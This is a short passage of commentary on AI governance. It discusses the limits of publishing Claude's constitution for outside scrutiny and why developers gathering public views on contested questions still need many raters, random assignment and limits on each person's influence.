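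Publishing the guide lets outsiders object to it, and Anthropic says it sought feedback from external experts. But readers can't tell from the text alone how an AI judge will apply it, particularly when the guide relies more on good judgement than on fixed rules, as Claude's constitution does. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify.

A small group can't represent the public on contested questions, even if everyone in it is honest. A developer that wants the public's view still needs ratings from many people it can't investigate individually, so it still needs random assignment and limits on each person's influence.
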